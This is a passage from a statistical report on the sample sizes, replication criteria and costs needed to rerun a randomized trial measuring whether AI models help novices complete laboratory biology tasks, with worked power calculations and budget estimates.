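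Detecting differences between subgroups takes even more participants. To find out whether AI helps biology students more than other novices, for example, a trial has to compare two differences, each with its own random error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that this takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. A trial that needs 253 people per arm to detect a doubling would therefore need about 1,000 per arm to detect a subgroup difference of comparable size.

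### Odds ratios and the power the trial really had

Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the observed base rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. In the internet-only arm, 5 people succeeded and 71 did not, so the odds were 5/71, or 0.070.

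An odds ratio differs from a risk ratio, although people often read it as one. Doubling the odds in this trial from 0.070 to 0.141 gives a success rate of 12.3% and a risk ratio of 1.88. Tripling them gives a success rate of 17.4% and a risk ratio of 2.65, so the trial has less power to detect an odds ratio of 3 than a true tripling of the success rate. The two measures are close when successes are rare and differ more as successes become common. On the cell culture task, where 55.3% succeeded without AI, doubling the odds would raise the success rate to only 71%, a risk ratio of 1.29.

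A plain normal approximation gives power of about 33% for an odds ratio of 2 and 67% for an odds ratio of 3, slightly below the published figures (own calculation). The one-sided Fisher's exact test that the team used has even less power, about 24% and 59% respectively, calculated over every possible pair of success counts (own calculation). On any of these figures, the trial was more likely than not to miss a doubling of the odds.

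### Dropout, rare successes and shared rooms

A trial can enrol the number of people the formula requires and still have less power than planned.

**Dropout.** Active Site aimed to enrol ten more people than it needed, about 6% of the target. However, 25 of the 153 participants (16%) left early or missed too many sessions, and none of them completed all three core tasks. The main analysis counts such people as failures, which shrinks the difference between the arms because people who leave cannot succeed with or without AI. If the planned success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% had been right for people who stayed, and 16% of each arm had left, the rates for everyone enrolled would have been 15.8% and 33.9%. The trial would then have needed 96 people per arm (own calculation). The usual allowance for dropout, dividing 75 by the 84% who stay, gives only 90.

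**Exact tests.** The formula assumes the z-test, but the team used Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, and so less powerful, because success counts are whole numbers. With five successes in Active Site's internet-only arm, 12 in the AI arm would have given a p-value of 0.064 and 13 would have given 0.041, so the trial needed 13 for a significant result. If both arms had a true success rate of 6.6%, the test would have produced a false positive only about 2% of the time, well under the permitted 5% (own calculation).

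A planner can correct for this by adding about $2/(p_2 - p_1)$ people to each arm. With a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling then takes about 282 people per arm instead of 253, and detecting a tripling takes about 95 instead of 81. Active Site's original plan would have needed about 84 per arm instead of 75.

**AI use in the comparison arm.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns that people in the comparison arm may use commercial AI tools after hours. If a share $c$ of that arm gets the full benefit of AI, the difference between the arms shrinks by that share, and the required sample grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-c)^2$. In the Active Site trial, the four people who admitted to occasional AI use made up 5% of the internet-only arm. Even if each had gained the full benefit, the trial would have needed only about 11%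 more people. If 20% of the arm had gained it, the trial would have needed about 56% more. People in the AI arm who never use the model also shrink the difference. Two of the 77 people in Active Site's AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the model.

**Shared rooms.** The formula also treats every participant as a separate piece of evidence. People who work side by side may copy a neighbour's technique, or all suffer from the same badly set incubator, and then their results resemble one another. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written $\rho$. It is 0 if people in the same room are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if everyone in a room succeeds or fails together. When everyone in a room belongs to the same arm, the design effect shows how many times larger the sample must be:

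$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$

Here $m$ is the number of people per room. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 150 people in ten rooms of 15, with five rooms per arm. If the correlation within rooms is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, so the 150 people provide as much information as 88 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much as 39.

Active Site's two arms worked in separate spaces, and each arm had a morning and an afternoon session. Separating the arms made it harder for internet-only participants to pick up AI advice by seeing others' work, but anything peculiar to one space affects only one arm and can look like an effect of AI. Participants worked independently and were not supposed to get outside help, so the correlation between outcomes within a group may have been close to zero. But with about 38 people in each of the four groups, even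 a hypothetical correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.74, which would reduce 153 participants to the equivalent of 88. The published analysis treats participants as independent, so if outcomes within groups were positively correlated, its intervals are somewhat too narrow and its p-values somewhat too small.

Adding people to the same rooms helps less and less, because a room can never provide more information than $1/\rho$ independent participants. At a correlation of 0.02 that limit is 50, so four groups could never provide more information than 200 independent participants, fewer than the 506 the table lists for a doubling. A larger rerun would do better to spread its participants over more rooms or sessions, and to report the intraclass correlation so that the next planner does not have to guess it.

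## What one rerun can confirm, rule out or leave open

An exact rerun of Active Site's trial would have 77 people in the AI arm, 76 in the internet-only arm, the same tasks and pass marks, and models that help novices as much or as little as the mid-2025 ones did. Statisticians have several criteria for deciding whether a rerun has replicated the original result, and with so few successes, these can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Most of the criteria are also meant for testing a claimed discovery, whereas Active Site's headline result was that it found no uplift.

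### When both trials find nothing significant

Under the most common criterion, a replication succeeds if both studies find statistically significant effects in the same direction. Active Site's primary endpoint was not significant, so no rerun can meet this criterion. A second non-significant result would not be enough to say that the original has replicated.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, explain why a replication shouldn't count as successful just because both it and the original study found no significant effect. A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence of anything, so a second one may add little information. The rule also rewards small reruns, because a trial with fewer people is less likely to find a significant effect. A large replication project in cancer biology used this rule, and 11 of its 15 null results passed. When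 Pawel and colleagues tested the same 15 pairs of results for evidence that the effect was absent or negligible, only 4 passed, even with a generous definition of "negligible".

For a same-size rerun of the Active Site trial, the rule is very easy to satisfy. These are own calculations that take the observed 6.6% as the true base rate:

| True effect of AI | Chance of a significant rerun, z-test | Chance of a significant rerun, Fisher's exact test | Chance that the rerun "confirms" the null result (Fisher) |
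|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% | 98% |
| 1.4-fold increase | 15% | 8% | 92% |
| Doubling | 39% | 29% | 71% |
| Tripling | 78% | 73% | 27% |

Active Site's pooled analysis suggested that AI raises success roughly 1.4-fold for a typical task. The rerun would detect an effect of that size about 15% of the time, and about half as often with the test the team used. If AI doubles the number of capable novices, the rerun would find no significant uplift about 70% of the time. A rerun with ten people per arm would repeat the null result 94% of the time even if AI tripled success (own calculation).

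Even for cell culture, which showed the strongest sign of uplift in the original trial, a same-size rerun would reach significance only about half the time if the original estimate is exactly right. With true success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, the chance of a significant result is about 53% with the z-test and 47% with Fisher's exact test (own calculations). The original result fell almost exactly on the threshold for significance, so about half of reruns would land on each side of it by chance. Reaching 80% power would take about 158 people per arm, twice the original number.

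Even odds of a significant result may be optimistic. Cell culture attracted attention because it showed the largest gain of any single task, and a gain that stands out for its size is probably partly due to chance. If the true gain is half the observed one, the rerun has about a 21% chance of significance.

Organisers can calculate odds like these before a rerun starts. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) does so for published findings, using a measure related to power called predictive power. This measure forecast the outcomes of three sets of replications from economics, psychology and other social sciences more accurately than prediction markets did. If Active Site published the odds in advance, readers would be less likely to treat a non-significant cell culture result as a refutation.

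### How much a significant rerun would exaggerate

If the rerun's result is statistically significant, its estimate will probably be too high. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this error with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only about 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem below about 50% power and grows quickly as power falls further.

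If five people in the internet-only arm succeed again, the AI arm will again need at least 13 successes for a significant result. That is a risk ratio of 2.6, so even if the true ratio is only 1.4, any significant estimate will be 2.6 or higher.

The internet-only arm may have more or fewer than five successes, which changes how many the AI arm needs for a significant result. With three in the internet-only arm, the AI arm needs 10, a 3.3-fold effect, and with eight it needs 17, a 2.1-fold effect. If the true effect is 1.4-fold, about four in five of the significant reruns have three or fewer successes in the internet-only arm (own calculation). Most of these significant results would therefore be due in large part to a comparison group that did poorly by chance, which is worth checking for whenever a small trial finds a large effect.

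If the true gain is 2.6 percentage points, a statistically significant rerun would show a gain of 10.6 points on average, about four times the true figure. If AI doubles the success rate, this exaggeration ratio is 1.9 (own calculations, averaged over every possible pair of counts).

A significant rerun would still be evidence that AI helps, because the test limits false positives to 5% whatever its power. The exaggeration ratio also depends on the true effect assumed, so a sceptic can always make the ratio larger by assuming a smaller effect. But the rerun can't reliably estimate the size of the effect. If 13 people succeeded with AI and five without it, the 90% interval for the difference in success rates would run from about 2 to 19 percentage points. A next trial planned around the 2.6-fold estimate would enrol about 120 people per arm for 80% power, but it would need nearly 1,300 per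 arm if the true effect were 1.4-fold.

### Results that would contradict the original

One trial can be significant and the other not even when their estimates are quite close, so checking each trial for significance does not show whether the two disagree. Leek, Patil and Peng proposed a more direct comparison in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015), and published it in a journal as *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016). They calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the rerun's estimate should fall 95% of the time if both studies measure the same true effect.

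A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval because it allows for chance in both studies. For the primary endpoint it is easiest to calculate with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is −0.236 for the original trial, with a standard error of 0.651. A same-size rerun should have about the same standard error:

$-0.236 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{0.651^2 + 0.651^2} = -2.04 \text{ to } 1.57$

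Converted back, the interval for the new risk ratio runs from about 0.13 to 4.8 (own calculation). That range extends from AI cutting the success rate by almost 90% to AI raising it almost fivefold, so nearly any plausible rerun result is compatible with the original.

The upper end is slightly too high, because a rerun with many successes would be more precise than the original. If we use the rerun's own standard error and assume five successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would need 20 successes, a risk ratio of 3.9, for the rerun to differ significantly from the original. With 13 successes in the AI arm, the rerun would be significant on its own but would not differ significantly from the non-significant original (p = 0.15), so it would be wrong to say that it had overturned the first trial.

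Psychology's replication record looks much better when judged by prediction intervals than by statistical significance. In one large project, only 36% of the studies were significant both times, but Leek and colleagues found that 77% of the replication estimates fell within or above their prediction intervals. They also simulated the project 100 times, assuming that every original estimate was exactly true, and the share of significant replications still varied between 66% and 89%.

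Their figures also give pessimists some support. Only about 2.5% of new estimates should have fallen below their prediction intervals, but about 23% did, so some of the original effects were probably exaggerated or depended on local conditions. *Realistic Expectations for Replications*, a later paper, warns in its full title that expecting too little is as bad as expecting too much. That applies here because a less precise original gives a wider prediction interval, which makes it harder for a rerun to fall outside it. Checking whether a rerun is compatible with Active Site's primary result therefore tests almost nothing.

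The range from 0.13 to 4.8 is also the minimum width for the interval, because it accounts only for chance. According to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), a prediction interval for a new study should also include heterogeneity, which a single trial cannot estimate. A rerun in another city, or with newer models, could therefore fall outside this range even if both trials were done correctly.

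### Effects the original was too small to see

Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) uses the original study's sample size to decide what counts as a failed replication. A replication undermines the original if it shows that the effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. Similarly, if someone reports a new planet and a larger telescope finds nothing there, the planet may still exist, but the first telescope was probably too weak to have seen it.

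Simonsohn's method tests whether a replication's estimate is significantly below the effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting. That threshold, 33% power, is a convention. If the estimate is neither significantly different from zero nor significantly below that effect, the replication is too noisy to count as a failure and the result is inconclusive.

Active Site's trial would have had 33% power on its primary endpoint if the success rate with AI were about 12.3%, or 5.8 points above the base rate (own calculation). The small-telescopes method, which uses this benchmark, fits the case awkwardly because Active Site did not report an effect. It can still serve as a fallback if nobody has defined an effect that matters, since a trial of this size would usually miss an effect below 5.8 points. But if AI truly makes no difference, a same-size rerun has only about a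 42% chance of showing that the effect is below 5.8 points. An 80% chance would take about 230 people per arm.

Cell culture, where Active Site reported an improvement, is closer to what Simonsohn had in mind. The original trial had 33% power to detect a gain of about 9.6 points. A same-size rerun would come out significantly below that gain only if the AI arm did worse than the other arm by at least 3.4 points. If AI makes no difference, this would happen about a third of the time. A rerun in which both arms did equally well would leave the question open, even though most people would call it a failure to replicate.

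### Weighing the rerun with a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, which is the conventional threshold for "substantial" evidence. Verhagen and Wagenmakers introduced a version for replications in 2014, and *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) extended it to most common experimental designs.

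In this version, one hypothesis is that there is no effect. The other is that the effect is what the original study suggested, with all of the original's uncertainty. Pawel and colleagues give a formula for estimates that are approximately normal, which works here with logarithms of risk ratios:

$\text{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}} \times \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y^2}{\sigma^2} - \frac{(y - m)^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}\right)\right]$

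Here $y$ and $\sigma$ are the rerun's estimate and its standard error, and $m$ and $s$ are those of the original trial. Values above 1 favour no effect.

The replication Bayes factor, which compares the hypothesis of no effect with the original estimate, is nearly useless on the primary endpoint. The original estimate was close to no effect and very uncertain, so the two hypotheses predict similar results. If the rerun repeats the original result of four successes against five, the Bayes factor is 1.3 in favour of no effect. If the result is 13 against five, which is statistically significant, the Bayes factor is 1.3 in the other direction (own calculations).

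The method works better on cell culture. A rerun with the same success rates as the original would give a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of the original effect, and one with equal success rates in both arms would give about 3 in favour of no effect. A factor of 3 is modest evidence, but it is more informative than the small telescopes verdict on a rerun with no difference. After such a rerun, someone who had thought a real effect twice as likely as no effect would think no effect slightly more likely.

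For a null result, it makes more sense to compare no effect with a specific effect that someone is worried about. Taking the original trial's nine successes as given, the four to five split is about 2.5 times as probable if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles success (own calculation), which weakly favours no effect. This ratio depends on the effect chosen for comparison, so the organisers should choose it before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick an effect so large that the data would easily count against it.

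### Ruling out an effect that matters

Equivalence testing addresses the safety question most directly. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure in which researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower bound. They then test separately whether the true effect is below the upper bound and whether it is above the lower bound. If both tests are significant, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

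A safety team mostly needs the test against the upper bound, because it wants to know whether AI helps novices too much. With a base rate of 6.6%, the success rate could not fall by 15 points. The test rules out the effect that matters at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is below that effect. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the 5% risk of error is all at one end.

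Small trials are surprisingly good at ruling out large effects. If AI makes no difference, the number of people needed per arm to exclude a rise of $\Delta$ is:

$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$

With a base rate $p$ of 6.6% and 80% power, excluding a 15-point rise takes about 34 people per arm. Detecting a rise of that size takes 66, as the earlier table of detectable effects shows, because the AI arm's success rate would then be 21.6%, and results vary much more at that rate than at 6.6%. Pawel and colleagues note that it usually takes more people to show that an effect is absent than to show that it is present, but that assumes tests in both directions and roughly constant variation, neither of which holds here.

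If AI makes no difference, a rerun of the same size would have about a 98% chance of ruling out a 15-point rise. This is the question a rerun could answer best, but the original trial already ruled out such a rise for the models of mid-2025, since the upper end of its 90% interval is 5.4 points (own calculation by Newcombe's method).

Smaller effects are much harder to exclude. Excluding a rise of 6.6 points, which would double the base rate, takes about 175 people per arm, and a rerun of the same size as the original trial would exclude it only half the time. If AI truly has a 1.4-fold effect, excluding the same rise takes about 575 people per arm, because the true effect is closer to the one being excluded.

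It also matters whether the organisers define the effect in percentage points or as a ratio:

| Effect to exclude | Per arm, in percentage points | Per arm, as a risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 15 points (3.3-fold) | 34 | 125 |
| Rise of 6.6 points (doubling) | 175 | 365 |

These calculations, made for this report, assume no true effect, a one-sided test at 5% and 80% power. Testing for a doubling of the success rate takes more participants than testing for a 6.6-point rise because the base rate is uncertain. A 6.6-point rise is a doubling only if 6.6% of novices succeed without AI. Active Site's data are compatible with a base rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and at 3% the same rise would more than triple the success rate.

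The original trial excludes a rise of 6.6 points at the 90% level, where the interval ends at 5.4 points, but it does not exclude a doubling, because the same test on the ratio gives a p-value of 0.08. The 95% interval that Hong and colleagues published ends at 6.9 points, so it does not exclude the 6.6-point rise either. A developer who had not chosen the scale and the level in advance could defend either conclusion.

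Researchers need to justify their choice of the smallest effect that matters. Lakens suggests that when they have no practical or theoretical basis for a bound, they can use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This is reasonable in a psychology laboratory but a bad idea for safety decisions. With about 76 people per arm, researchers would treat any increase short of a tripling of capable novices as negligible because they lacked the budget to detect it.

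### The small counts

All these sample sizes use approximations that are inaccurate when few people succeed. With 34 people per arm and a base rate of 6.6% in both arms, each arm has about a 10% chance of no successes. Calculated over every possible pair of success counts with Newcombe's intervals, the chance of excluding a 15-point rise is about 74%, below the intended 80%. If the true base rate is 14.5%, the upper end of the plausible range, the required sample size doubles to about 68 per arm.

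When a result is close to the threshold for significance, the choice of method can decide the conclusion. If 12 people succeeded with AI and five without it, Fisher's exact test would just miss significance, but Newcombe's 90% interval would lie just above zero. The comparison with the original trial also depends on the scale. The rerun needs 20 successes in the AI arm to differ significantly from the original if the effect is measured as a ratio, but only 14 if it is measured in percentage points. The organisers of a rerun should therefore register which test, interval and scale they will use, and publish the raw counts so that others can try the alternatives.

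If five of the 76 people in the internet-only arm succeed again, the possible results of a same-size rerun divide as follows (own calculations, with Fisher's exact test for uplift and Newcombe's interval for exclusion):

| Successes in the AI arm | If a 15-point rise is the effect that matters | If a 6.6-point rise is the effect that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 5 to 10 | Ruled out | Inconclusive |
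| 11 or 12 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 13 or more | Significant uplift | Significant uplift |

Only two possible counts would be inconclusive for a team worried about a 15-point rise, but every count from 5 to 12 would be inconclusive for a team worried about a 6.6-point rise. The chance of a count in that range is 58% if AI has no effect, 82% if it raises success 1.4-fold and 77% if it doubles success. The second team should therefore expect an inconclusive rerun and plan from the start either to enrol more people or to pool the result with the original.

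## What a trial costs and what limits its size

The 2025 Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year, according to Righetti's essay for METR. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or about $80 for each hour they were scheduled to spend in the laboratory (own calculations). Detecting a doubling in the number of novices who succeed would take about 506 participants. Whether a trial that large is affordable depends on how much of the $1.9 million grows with the number of participants.

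Righetti argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because leading biology benchmarks cost about as much as trials. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biology research, an estimated $2.9 million. This comparison makes trials look a little better than they should. A developer can run a finished benchmark on its next model for very little money, whereas a second trial needs new participants for another eight weeks. Righetti responds that most benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models outscore experts. But trials also become outdated quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, found certain mistakes only in the older models.

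Very little of the money can have been spent on AI. The heaviest user in the trial by Hong and colleagues used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use), which would cost $140 even at an assumed price of $100 per million tokens.

### Fixed costs and costs per participant

The simplest model of a trial's cost $C$ has two parts:

$C = F + cn$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost, which covers things like designing the tasks and equipping the laboratory, $c$ is the cost of each participant, and $n$ is the number of participants. Nobody has published the split between $F$ and $c$ for the Active Site trial. The table tries three splits, using the earlier sample sizes for 80% power with a one-sided test at 5% (own calculations):

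| True effect of AI | Participants | 75% of $1.9M fixed | 50% fixed | Nothing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 162 | $1.9M | $2.0M | $2.0M |
| Doubling | 506 | $3.0M | $4.1M | $6.3M |
| 1.4-fold increase | 2,586 | $9.5M | $17.0M | $32.1M |

Righetti writes that "most costs are fixed", which points to the left of the table. But this may mean only that the cost hardly depends on the number of AI models, since the same sentence adds that giving participants another model is straightforward once they have been recruited. If so, the remark is not evidence about the cost of adding more people.

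Wages suggest that the estimates in the 75% column are too low. Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician*, a job advertisement for novices to work in its laboratory in summer 2026, offers $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400, or about $4,300 to $6,500 per participant over 156 hours. If 75% of the 2025 budget was fixed, only $3,100 per participant was left for everything else, which is less than $20 an hour even before materials. If 50% was fixed, $6,200 was left, which covers most of the 2026 pay range but little else. Each participant also needs a bench, a laptop, a phone and materials for as many attempts as they like, and staff have to assess every attempt. Pay in 2025 may have been lower, but $4.1 million still looks like a more realistic starting point for a trial of 506 people than $3.0 million.

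Fixed costs also make small reruns poor value. Halving the number of participants in the original trial would save an eighth of the budget if 75% of it is fixed, or a quarter if 50% is, but the power to detect a tripling would fall from about 78% to 52% (own calculation, normal approximation). A team repeating its own trial already has the tasks, the software and perhaps the laboratory, so a rerun with the same number of people should cost it less than $1.9 million. It would save the same amount on a rerun of any size.

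### When the laboratory is full

Laboratory space limits the size of a trial, but the simple model assumes there is always room for one more participant. Active Site ran two shifts a day, with about 77 people in the laboratory at a time, and assigned people to arms within each shift to ensure there were enough benches. It had aimed for 160 participants, so suppose that was the laboratory's limit. A 161st participant would then require a second laboratory or a second eight-week round. A second laboratory would need a lease, equipment and safety staff, most of which the organisers would have to pay for before the laboratory work began. A second round would mean paying rent and salaries for longer.

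A more realistic formula splits the fixed cost into $F_1$, which the organisers pay once, and $F_2$, which they pay again for every laboratory or round:

$C = F_1 + F_2 \lceil n/160 \rceil + cn$

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If half of the fixed cost recurs with each extra round, a trial of 506 people needs four rounds and costs about $5.1 million if 75% of the original cost was fixed, or $5.5 million if 50% was. Detecting a 1.4-fold effect needs 17 rounds and costs about $21 million or $25 million, respectively. These figures are this report's own calculations, and the assumption that half recurs is a guess. The original split now matters much less, because extra participants who fill another laboratory are no longer cheap even when the fixed share is high.

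Steps like these can make it sensible to depart from the textbook sample size. With 480 people instead of 506, the organisers would fill the laboratory exactly three times. Power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to 78%, and they would save between $0.6 million and $0.8 million under the same assumptions.

Running the rounds one after another also takes time. The autumn edition of Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician* advertises a second round starting on 24 September 2026, 90 days after the first. At that pace, four rounds take about eleven months and 17 take just over four years. Developers launched four frontier models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, so the last participants in a long series would be using very different AI from the first. For detecting a 1.4-fold effect, this change in the AI is probably a more serious obstacle than the price.

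Reaching 506 participants may take more than four rounds. According to both advertisements, recruits will work alongside about 40 others. If that is the number in one arm during one shift, the 2026 rounds are about as large as the 2025 trial. If it is everyone in the building, each round has only about 80 people, and reaching 506 would take seven rounds.

### Reviews, recruits and operations staff

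A trial with human participants and living cells needs both ethics and biosafety approval. For the 2025 trial, an institutional review board examined the ethics and had to approve every amendment, while a biosafety committee examined the laboratory work. The laboratory worked at biosafety level 2, a standard for materials of moderate risk, and all participants took safety training before they started. Active Site assigned trained safety officers to watch them throughout. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend constant observation, ideally by several people taking notes independently. Reviewing an unchanged protocol a second time should be quicker, but each additional room increases the supervision needed.

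Finding participants may be harder than supervising them. Under the summer 2026 advertisement, applicants must have less than two weeks of laboratory experience and either hold a bachelor's degree or be studying for one. They must also be able to attend in person for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, with no holiday longer than three days. In 2025 the team fell slightly short of its recruitment target even after advertising across greater Boston. A trial of 506 would need more than three times as many participants. They would have to come from the same city or from another, where volunteers might differ.

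The autumn advertisement shows how recruitment can change a trial. It asks only for "limited" experience and admits graduate students in chemistry, whom the summer advertisement excluded. It also runs during term, when students who are free every morning may be quite different from those who are free in July. The change in eligibility or in timing could shift the base rate. The autumn advertisement also replaces a 15-minute screening call with a one-hour interview on site. At an hour each, interviewing 506 successful applicants would take one person more than twelve working weeks, not counting interviews with those rejected.

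People with laboratory skills cost more. Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*, an advertisement for people with at least three months of relevant research experience, offers $30 an hour and a $2,000 bonus for 12 or 16 weeks of half-days, or roughly $9,000 to $11,000 per person (own calculation). The advertisement does not describe a controlled trial, but it gives an idea of the wages in a study of whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

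Righetti considers a shortage of talent the main barrier, especially of people who are excellent at operations. In the 2025 trial, the team had to block AI in one arm, keep the assessors blinded, have an independent statistician do the random assignment, and have a three-member committee decide who had attended enough. A lapse in any of these could spoil the whole comparison, and money alone does not prevent lapses.

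### What secrecy adds

If participants use an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, the organisers may want to vet everyone who will see its answers, including the novices. Vetting takes time, and students who are free for the summer may be back in lectures before it is finished. Every extra $1,000 spent on vetting and securing each participant adds about $0.5 million to the cost of a 506-person trial.

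It also makes good staff harder to find. *Active Site*, a page about the nonprofit's projects by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, lists operational security and an ability to handle sensitive information as requirements for applicants, along with technical skill. Few people who have run trials will also meet requirements like these.

Organisers can avoid the problem by recruiting people who already work at a secure site, as the Los Alamos team did. But a single employer has a limited number of staff who have never worked in a wet lab and can spare eight weeks, and these staff may do better or worse than the Boston students, with or without AI. Secrecy also makes it harder to add a second laboratory, since the organisers would have to secure that one too. Confidential reruns are therefore likely to stay small, even when the sponsor could pay for larger ones.

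### The cancer biology project

Laboratory replication projects can end up much smaller than planned even without human participants. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. By 2020 it had published detailed plans for 87 of them and completed 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the other 143 were not completed.

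The team wanted at least 80% power to detect each original effect, but the data needed to calculate the sample size were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. For 68%, the original researchers shared none of it when asked. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough to repeat it, so the team had to ask the original researchers for details. For 32% of the experiments, they were no help or did not reply. Once laboratory work began, 67% of the peer-reviewed protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

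*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers for which the team published a plan but did not finish the work. For four of these papers, the team started experiments but stopped without obtaining any outcomes.

Active Site is much better placed than an outside team to repeat its own trial, because it knows what it did and has published its statistical plan and analysis code. An outside team repeating a confidential trial would face the same shortage of data and detail as the cancer project, this time because the original team was not allowed to share them. Any team could still run into the kind of trouble the cancer project had once work was under way. Active Site had to loosen its own pass marks, so a budget for a trial with new tasks should include a proper pilot.

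### Trials and release schedules

Righetti writes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and a trial takes far longer. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers might see results before publication, but they would still have to wait for the eight weeks of sessions to end.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that laboratory uplift trials are too expensive and slow to run for every model release. They also reject relying on a single baseline trial, because models change quickly and even a new user interface could alter the result. They suggest that a consortium run one or more large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then turn those points into a benchmark that developers can use on every new model.

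Righetti agrees that a trial for every release is probably infeasible, but is more optimistic about what a good team could do. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, about two a year, to check whether the benchmarks used in between are still a good guide. AI companies could fund them jointly, or government institutes could run them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was already one of the 2025 trial's three funders. Righetti's condition is that the developer must still be able to tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem six months after release. This is possible for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

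The two positions overlap, since both use occasional trials to make quick tests more trustworthy. Active Site wants MATS fellows to use data from a new 2026 novice study to predict how participants would have done with a different model, and to build a simulated laboratory for testing new models when they are released. Rodriguez and colleagues did a more limited version of this when they used transcripts from 2025 to compare old and new models. None of this work needs bench space. But better advice in a transcript does not show that a novice would have followed it correctly, so researchers still have to check the predictions in a real laboratory.

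On cost, Righetti is right about trials of the original size. Two a year would cost at most $3.8 million at the 2025 price. The argument is weaker for trials large enough to detect a doubling, because larger trials and more frequent trials need the same bench space. With room for 160 people and a new round every 90 days, one laboratory could test 320 people in six months, which gives about 63% power to detect a doubling (own calculation). Skilled staff could run those rounds well, but the laboratory would not have room for 506 people in that time.

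### Adding an AI arm to an existing trial

Organisers can test another model for much less money by adding an arm to a trial that is already going ahead. The new arm shares the tasks, approvals, staff and, above all, the internet-only arm. If the laboratory has room, 77 more people cost about $0.24 million when 75% of the original budget is fixed and $0.48 million when half is. Even if nothing is fixed, the new arm costs about half as much as a new trial, because it needs no second comparison group (own calculations). Letting the existing AI arm use the extra model as well costs even less, but then nobody can tell which model made the difference.

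The arm has to start at the right time, because people who join in week five still need their full eight weeks and a fair comparison needs internet-only participants who worked under the same conditions. Righetti mentions a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting as new models come out. Such a trial could compare each AI group with internet-only participants from the same months, and the laboratory would not stand empty between rounds.

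Adding an arm to a trial does not test whether the first result was luck, because both AI arms are compared with the same internet-only arm. If that arm does badly by chance, both models look good. If neither model helps but the first comparison is significant by chance, the second has about a 24% chance of being significant too, compared with 5% if each comparison had its own internet-only arm (own calculation, for arms of equal size, with the normal approximation). Success with two models in one trial is therefore much weaker confirmation than success in two trials. A faulty scoring rule or an unusual group of recruits would also affect both comparisons. A real rerun needs its own internet-only arm, which is a large part of why it costs more than an added arm.

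## Getting more information from each participant

The primary endpoint of the Active Site trial reduced up to 156 hours of laboratory work per person to a single pass or fail, and 144 of the 153 participants failed. Those 144 differed widely in what they had done. If everyone who produced virus had first passed cell culture, as the rules required, then 14 of the 144 had passed two of the three core tasks, all but cloning (own calculation). Others never asked for cloning materials. An analysis that uses these differences can extract more information from the same number of people, which matters when money or bench space rules out a larger trial. However, it usually measures something further from what a safety team needs to know.

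### Milestones

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each core task and for RNA quantification, an easier standard that counts as partial success. In cloning, for example, one acceptable product was enough for the milestone, while success took two perfect ones. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Task | Reached the milestone (AI / internet) | One-sided p-value | Succeeded (AI / internet) |
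|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 / 49 | 0.099 | 53 / 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 / 18 | 0.307 | 12 / 14 |
| Virus production | 10 / 10 | 0.607 | 14 / 9 |
| RNA quantification | 14 / 7 | 0.084 | 8 / 5 |

The AI arm was ahead on three milestones and level on the fourth, but no difference was significant. This was partly because the milestones came late in each task, when most people who were going to fail had already failed.

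An easier standard also doesn't raise power if AI has less effect on whether participants meet it. In cell culture, the gap between the arms was 13.6 percentage points for success and 10.9 for the milestone. If those gaps are the true effects, a trial needs about 220 people per arm to detect the effect on the milestone with 80% power, compared with 158 for the effect on success (own calculation).

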